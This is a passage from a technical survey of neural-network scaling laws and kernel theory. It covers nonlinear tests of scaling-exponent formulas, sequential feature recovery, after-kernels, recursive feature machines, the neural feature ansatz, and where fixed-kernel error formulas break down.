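A linear model may not describe nonlinear networks, so Bordelon and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to check. They first used points on a circle and networks of depth 4 with 512 neurons per layer. The target was a sum of waves in which frequency k had amplitude k^(−q). For ReLU networks this gives δ = q − 1/2, so they could make the task easier or harder by changing q. The formula predicted the exponents very accurately above and below δ = 1.

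Changing the network can also change δ. Squaring the ReLU makes the initial kernel's eigenvalues fall faster, which halves δ for the same target. With q = 1, δ drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the predicted exponent drops from 0.67 to 0.4. A smoother activation function thus makes this rough target harder to learn, and the trained networks changed as the formula predicts.

The other tests used a million artificial images of digits and the CIFAR-5m images. The formula again worked well on the digits. On CIFAR-5m, convolutional networks with strong feature learning followed the predicted curve at first, then improved faster than the curve. A likely reason is that these networks build features outside the span of the initial ones, which cannot happen in the model.

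The formula cannot be compared directly with the exponents of Vyas and colleagues. Their exponents apply to the number of examples in a training set that the network reuses, while χ applies to the number of steps when every example is new. The two exponents differ even when features are fixed and there is no noise, where they are αδ and δ respectively. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, and both find that predictions from fixed features underestimate how quickly networks improve on images.

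Since χ increases with δ, an architecture that does better than another when both train lazily should also do better when both learn features. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that kernels could therefore help screen architectures with little compute, but say the prediction needs more testing.

### Power laws from features learned one at a time

In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the initial kernel still determines the order in which modes are learned. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law that does not involve the initial kernel.

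The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. The target first computes many hidden features, each a random polynomial of degree k in the inputs. It then adds up the squares of these features, with the i-th feature's weight proportional to i^(−ω), and applies a function of one variable to the sum. The target's leading part has degree 2k, so a rotation-invariant kernel needs more than about d^(2k) examples to learn that part. With d = 100 and k = 2, that is 100 million examples.

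The learning method works layer by layer. It averages a matrix built from the degree-k polynomials of each input, weighted by the response, and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Feature i adds an eigenvalue of size i^(−ω), and the noise in the matrix has size √(d^k/n). The feature becomes visible when its eigenvalue exceeds the noise, which happens at about

n = d^k·i^(2ω)

examples. The strongest feature needs about 10,000 examples in the case of d = 100 and k = 2, and the tenth needs 100 times as many if ω = 1.

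Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp, so that with substantially less data the method does not find the feature at all. Each feature is thus learned abruptly, but there are many of them and their thresholds are spread out. The error is the total squared strength of the features not yet found. For ω above 1/2 it falls as

(n/d^k)^(−(1 − 1/(2ω))).

With ω = 1, 100 times more data reveals 10 times more features and reduces the error by a factor of 10. Diagonal and quadratic networks reach the same exponent with their best penalty, if the squared strengths here replace the squared coefficients there.

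The power-law result is proved only for a linear final function. In simulations with up to 800 inputs, features appeared in the predicted order, although the jumps were smoother than in the limit. Simulations with a nonlinear final function gave similar results. The method is also given the target's layer structure. It is a spectral algorithm, not a neural network trained by gradient descent, though Wortsman Zurich and colleagues cite earlier work that connects the two.

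A smooth power law is therefore weak evidence for a fixed kernel. It can come from a fixed list of eigenvalues, from a kernel that grows during training, or from many features that the network learns one after another. Telling these apart requires looking at the features as well as the loss.

### Larger and newer networks

A search found no 2025 or 2026 studies that repeat the exponent comparison of Vyas and colleagues on larger models. One obvious obstacle is the size of the table of kernel values, which has about 4 billion entries for 64,000 images and would have a trillion for a million images. The best direct evidence that networks and their NTKs have different exponents on images therefore still dates from 2022 and comes from fairly small networks.

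The closest recent experiment is by Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and tracked the NTK during training. The test loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 whether they widened a network on a small data set or gave a small network more data. But widening increased the number of directions that contribute substantially to the kernel, while adding data reduced it.

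Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for the width at which networks start to behave like kernel methods. The kernel's relative change during training began to shrink at about 500 neurons on the two simpler data sets and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Some layers of large language models are more than ten times wider, so they suggest that these models may be partly in the kernel regime.

That extrapolation is doubtful because their networks started from weights that lead to the kernel limit and were trained on little data, both of which favour lazy training. More data and harder tasks should move the transition to larger widths, and mean-field scaling would remove it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes practical networks as often operating far from the lazy limit.

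The evidence for language models is only indirect. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a fixed-feature model to predict that optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, which even out the speeds at which different modes are learned, should improve the scaling exponent. Results from Wen and co-authors (2025) suggest that the benefit of these optimisers shrinks as language models grow. One of the explanations the 2026 paper considers most likely is that larger models learn features that already even out these speeds, so the choice of optimiser has less effect. This is a conjecture, and the theory needed to test it does not exist yet. Maleki and colleagues note that rigorous work on scaling laws has only recently extended to shallow networks that learn features, and that none of it covers transformers or attention.

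## Can a kernel that changes during training repair the account?

Defenders of kernel theory reply that even when a trained network behaves differently from its initial kernel, it may still be a kernel predictor, with a kernel that training has shaped. This is exactly true in some cases, but it helps to predict the network's error only if one can also predict that kernel.

### The path kernel

The most general version of the reply is a formula that Domingos published in 2020. If a model trains with very small steps on half the mean squared error, its final output is

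f(x) = starting output + (1/n) Σ_i ∫ e_i(t)K_t(x, x_i) dt,

where e_i(t) is the error on example i at time t and K_t is the NTK at the current weights. At each moment, training changes the output at x by the current errors multiplied by the current kernel, and the integral adds up these changes. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to random batches and to optimisers such as Adam, for smooth networks and with a remainder proportional to the learning rate.

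The formula holds for any smooth model, including one that memorises random labels, so it cannot explain why a network predicts well. Evaluating it also requires the model's whole training trajectory. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, note that the formula is not kernel regression in the usual sense. Kernel regression gives each training example one coefficient, whereas here an example's weight also depends on the input x.

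### The after-kernel

A simpler candidate is the after-kernel, the NTK at the final weights. Regression on the training data with this kernel does not always reproduce the trained network. For example, the earlier two-input network with s = 0.1 learned the coefficients (0.131, 0.434), but ridgeless regression with its after-kernel gives (0.098, 0.451).

Weight decay can close this gap. Suppose training minimises half the mean squared error plus (ρ/2)‖W‖², where W lists all the weights, and comes to rest. The gradient is then zero, so

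W = (1/(nρ)) Σ e_i∇f(x_i),

where e_i is the remaining error on example i. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. For any such function, W·∇f(x) = 2f(x). Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x) therefore gives

f(x) = (1/(2nρ)) Σ e_iK(x, x_i),

which is kernel ridge regression with the after-kernel and a penalty of 2ρ. Lauditi and colleagues found the same contrast in a network with 5,000 hidden neurons trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images. Kernel regression matched the network's predictions with weight decay but not without it.

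After-kernels can be much better than initial kernels. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) trained networks with about 100,000 weights to distinguish pairs of digits, or cats from dogs, then fitted a support vector machine with each network's after-kernel. For fully connected networks on digits and convolutional networks on cats and dogs, a few passes through the data greatly improved the kernel. For much of training, the support vector machine was also more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually caught up. Higher learning rates produced better kernels, even when all the networks reached the same training loss.

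Long used the same images to train each network and to fit its kernel, so the kernel already contained information about the labels, which matters for predicting error. Vyas and colleagues found in 2022 that no single after-kernel reproduces a network's learning curve. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that a ResNet's test loss fell faster than the eigenvalues of its after-kernel predicted, apparently because the kernel was still changing. Computing an after-kernel also requires a trained network, and one could measure that network's test error directly.

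### Recursive feature machines

Another approach is to give a kernel method its own way of learning features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, call theirs the recursive feature machine. It uses a Laplace kernel in which a matrix M determines how much each input direction counts towards the distance:

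K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))/w).

Let ∇ₓf be the list of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the inputs, as opposed to the weights. The method has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix and fit kernel regression.
2. Compute ∇ₓf at every training input.
3. Average the matrices ∇ₓf(∇ₓf)ᵀ over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with this average, refit, and repeat from step 2.

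The matrix from step 3 is the average gradient outer product, or gradient matrix for short. Suppose the prediction is (x₁ + x₂)² and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) times (1, 1), so all four entries of the gradient matrix are 8. Its eigenvalue is 16 along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1). With this matrix as M, two inputs that differ only along (1, −1) are at distance zero, so the kernel treats them as the same input. For any multi-index target, the true gradient is a combination of the hidden directions, so the gradient matrix is zero along every direction perpendicular to them.

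In one test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks. Each had a small star in one corner, and the star's colour indicated the class. The first kernel fit classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of the test images. Repeating the steps raised test accuracy to 100%, as M gave more weight to the star's pixels.

On 121 small tabular tasks, the method averaged 85.4% accuracy, against 79.4% for neural networks. The ordinary Laplace kernel, which does not learn features, reached 83.8%, so most of this lead did not come from feature learning.

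### Finding the directions before the function

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that the gradients of a kernel fit can reveal the hidden directions of a multi-index target well before the fit predicts accurately.

One of their targets is z + He₄(z)/√24, where z = u·x and He₄ is the fourth Hermite polynomial. The two terms contribute equally to the target's variance. A fixed kernel needs about d⁴ examples to learn both, or 100 million at d = 100. With between d and d² examples, it learns only the linear term, so about half the variance remains as error. But the gradient of the linear term is u, so the leading eigenvector of the gradient matrix already points along u.

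The next step adds a constant c to the diagonal of the gradient matrix and uses the result as the new M. If the gradient matrix has eigenvalues of at least a along the hidden directions, these directions are stretched relative to the others by a factor of at least √(1 + a/c). For a = 1 and c = 0.01, this bound is about ten.

The theorem covers polynomial targets and inputs whose entries are 1 or −1. No single entry may carry too much of a hidden direction, and the part of the target that the first fit learns must involve every hidden direction. The last condition matters most. The earlier target z³ − 3z has no linear or quadratic part for the first fit to learn, so the theorem requires more than d³ examples, no fewer than the fixed kernel needs. A neural network that takes two gradient steps on each example can find this target's hidden direction from about d examples.

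The proof also does not cover the second fit. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the stretched inputs let this fit learn higher-degree terms, but the conjecture assumes a fresh set of inputs, whereas the method reuses the old ones. In their simulations with 100 inputs, the method found the hidden directions while its test error was still large. Repeating the steps then reduced both the test error and the error in the estimated directions.

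### A version with exact dynamics

If the predictor is linear, one can follow all the rounds exactly. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, study responses that are lists of numbers, equal to a low-rank matrix E times the input plus noise. With unlimited isotropic data, each singular direction of E evolves separately. If E has singular value c in some direction, the fitted value there is

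c·b/(b + ρ),

where b is the kernel's weight on that direction and starts at 1. In the next round b equals the fitted value, apart from a small constant that keeps it positive. The fraction b/(b + ρ) has the same form as the learnability in the kernel error formula, but b now depends on the target.

For ρ = 0.2 and a negligible constant, the fits are as follows:

| Singular value of E | First fit | Second fit | Third fit | Limit |
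|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0 |

The first fit is ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks every value by the same factor. The limit instead subtracts 0.2 from large values and sets small ones to zero, as weight decay did in diagonal and quadratic networks. The first update finds the relevant directions, and later rounds only change their weights.

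With n examples in d input dimensions, the learned matrix stays within about √(d/n) of its unlimited-data value in every round, and this error does not build up even though every round uses the same data. But the result requires n to be much larger than d. In the proportional limit, where the exact curves for linear regression apply, √(d/n) does not shrink.

### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed recursive feature machines because they believe neural networks learn features in much the same way. If W is now the weight matrix of one layer, then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx, so WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that training makes WᵀW proportional to the gradient matrix for that layer's input, or to some power of it.

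In 2022 they trained networks with five hidden layers on the 121 tabular tasks and found median correlations above 0.85 between the two matrices. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlations were at least 0.97. The gradient matrix also showed that a network trained to detect lipstick relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing everyone's eyes in the same way lowered it by 27.2.

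Their proofs cover restricted cases, such as a single training example or later layers that stay random. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) explains part of the relation as a consequence of gradient descent and derives how the relation develops early in training from simple statistics of the inputs and labels.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, object that the ansatz is an educated guess, and replace it with an equation that must hold when training with weight decay comes to rest. The derivation uses the same zero-gradient condition as the after-kernel calculation, this time for one layer. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives, for squared error and the first layer,

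WᵀW = (1/(nρ)) Σ e_i∇ₓf(x_i)x_iᵀ.

Unlike the gradient matrix, this formula includes the errors and the inputs themselves. The two differ on a data set built to separate them, which has the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and in which almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the prediction is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the gradient matrix. But the network must also represent the much larger term x₃x₄ for the few other inputs, so most of its weight goes to x₃ and x₄. In a trained network, the similarity to WᵀW was 0.994 for the new formula and below 0.068 for the gradient matrix.

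The difference is smaller on ordinary data. A later version of the paper, *FACT*, reports first-layer correlations on CIFAR-10 of 0.90 for the new formula and 0.72 for the square root of the gradient matrix. However, the new formula fits poorly until near the end of training.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also ran recursive feature machines with their matrix in place of the gradient matrix. On 120 tabular tasks the two versions reached 85.2% and 85.1%. Because a different rule works about as well, the success of recursive feature machines is weak evidence that networks follow the ansatz.

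### Solving for the kernel

The ansatz and its replacement both relate properties of an already trained network. Lauditi and colleagues instead calculate the adapted kernel without training a network. They consider infinitely wide networks, scaled to preserve feature learning and trained with weight decay, with or without added noise.

The calculation has to be self-consistent because the kernel determines the errors of the fit, the errors determine how the hidden representations change, and those representations determine the kernel. For noisy training, the algorithm starts from the lazy kernels and adjusts the kernels of all the layers until they satisfy the equations. It then predicts by ordinary kernel ridge regression with the last layer's kernel. The limiting column of the table above gives the solution to a small problem of this kind, in which b must equal c·b/(b + ρ). For c above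 ρ, the relevant solution is b = c − ρ.

The resulting kernels had lower test loss than lazy kernels on benchmark data sets and matched the hidden representations of trained networks. Lauditi and colleagues cite work in which Rubin and co-authors use related theories to explain sharp transitions in trained networks when settings such as the prior variance of the weights change.

These theories make it possible to compute more before training, but not everything:

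| Quantity | What one needs to compute it |
|---|---|
| Initial NTK | Architecture |
| Eigenvalues of the initial NTK | Architecture and input distribution |
| Gradient matrix of a first kernel fit | Kernel and training data |
| Self-consistent adapted kernel | Architecture, training settings and training data |
| After-kernel, or either side of the ansatz | A trained network |

A self-consistent kernel depends on the training set, so it has to be solved for again with each new set of examples. The fixed-kernel formula, by contrast, gives the average error for every n from a single list of eigenvalues and target coefficients.

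### Rescaling a kernel and changing its directions

How much of the old theory still applies depends on how the kernel changes. If training multiplies the whole kernel by c, ridge regression with penalty ρ makes the same predictions as it would with the old kernel and a penalty of ρ/c. Without a penalty, the predictions don't change. The error formula still holds with ρ replaced by ρ/c, provided c is nearly the same for every training set.

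According to Lauditi and colleagues, the changes are this mild in several theories of Bayesian networks when the number of examples grows in proportion to the width. The average prediction matches that of a lazy network, and only the variance depends on the ratio of examples to width. Lazy kernels no longer describe the predictions when the number of examples is fixed and the width goes to infinity under the scaling that preserves feature learning.

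Changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues has a larger effect. In the two-input network with s = 0.1, the x₂ part of the kernel grew more than twice as much as the x₁ part. This moved the after-kernel's fit towards x₂, away from the (0.2, 0.4) that equal growth would have given.

Training can also change the eigenfunctions. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, but once a network's neurons align with a hidden direction u, functions of u·x have much larger eigenvalues than similar functions along other directions. Multiplying the kernel by a constant cannot produce this change.

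### How much the features change, and how useful the change is

Göring, London and colleagues argue in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) that most definitions of feature learning measure the size of the change rather than how much it helps. They measure how much it helps by subtracting the network's test error from that of its NTK. This gap became large after about 1,000 examples on staircase targets, but the two errors were similar up to about 10,000 examples on CIFAR-10.

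Their main test compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain nothing that could help on new data, so a measure of useful features should separate the two cases. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, neither the change in the NTK nor a measure of how few features of the last hidden layer account for the output separated them. On staircase targets, the change in the NTK separated the two cases at about 3,000 examples, but the difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100.

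The rescaling result is the least convincing part. Göring and colleagues report that rescaling hardly changed test error, but also describe the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable afterwards. These statements are hard to reconcile given the large difference in error before rescaling. The shuffled-label comparison does not depend on the rescaling result and is enough to show that large changes in features need not be useful.

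Feature learning may still affect generalisation. A single number for the size of the kernel's change leaves out its direction, and a larger eigenvalue helps only if the target has a large coefficient on that mode. The adaptive kernel theories keep this information because they calculate the predictions directly. The gap that Göring and colleagues define measures how useful the change is, but computing it requires the network's test error, so it cannot predict that error.

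### What survives of the error formula

The formula still applies, under its usual assumptions, to any kernel chosen independently of the examples used in the final fit. For example, one can learn features from one data set, freeze them, and fit the output weights on another. Modes with large eigenvalues are still learned first, and a penalty still limits the effect of noise.

When the same examples also shape the kernel, the recovered shares of all the modes can add up to more than the fixed budget of n, because the learned kernel differs from target to target. With the single training input (1, 2), the two-input network at s = 0.1 recovers 0.131 of the target x₁ and 0.892 of the target x₂, a total of 1.02 from one example. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 noiseless examples and very small weight decay, the best fit of a diagonal network recovers almost all of any target that depends on a single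 input. The shares then add up to nearly 10,000, about ten times the number of examples.

Noise causes the opposite problem. The formula's derivation treats the features as independent of the noise in the responses, but a network can choose features because they happen to fit that noise. Suppose the responses are pure noise with variance σ², and a method picks the one input out of 10,000 that correlates best with them over 100 examples. The correlation will be about 0.4, so the fitted coefficient adds about 0.16σ² to the test error. An input chosen in advance would add only 0.01σ² on average, so applying the fixed-kernel formula to the selected input understates the added error about 16-fold. Fitting the output weights to new examples, as Ba and colleagues did, avoids this mistake, but ordinary training uses the same examples to learn the features and fit the output weights.
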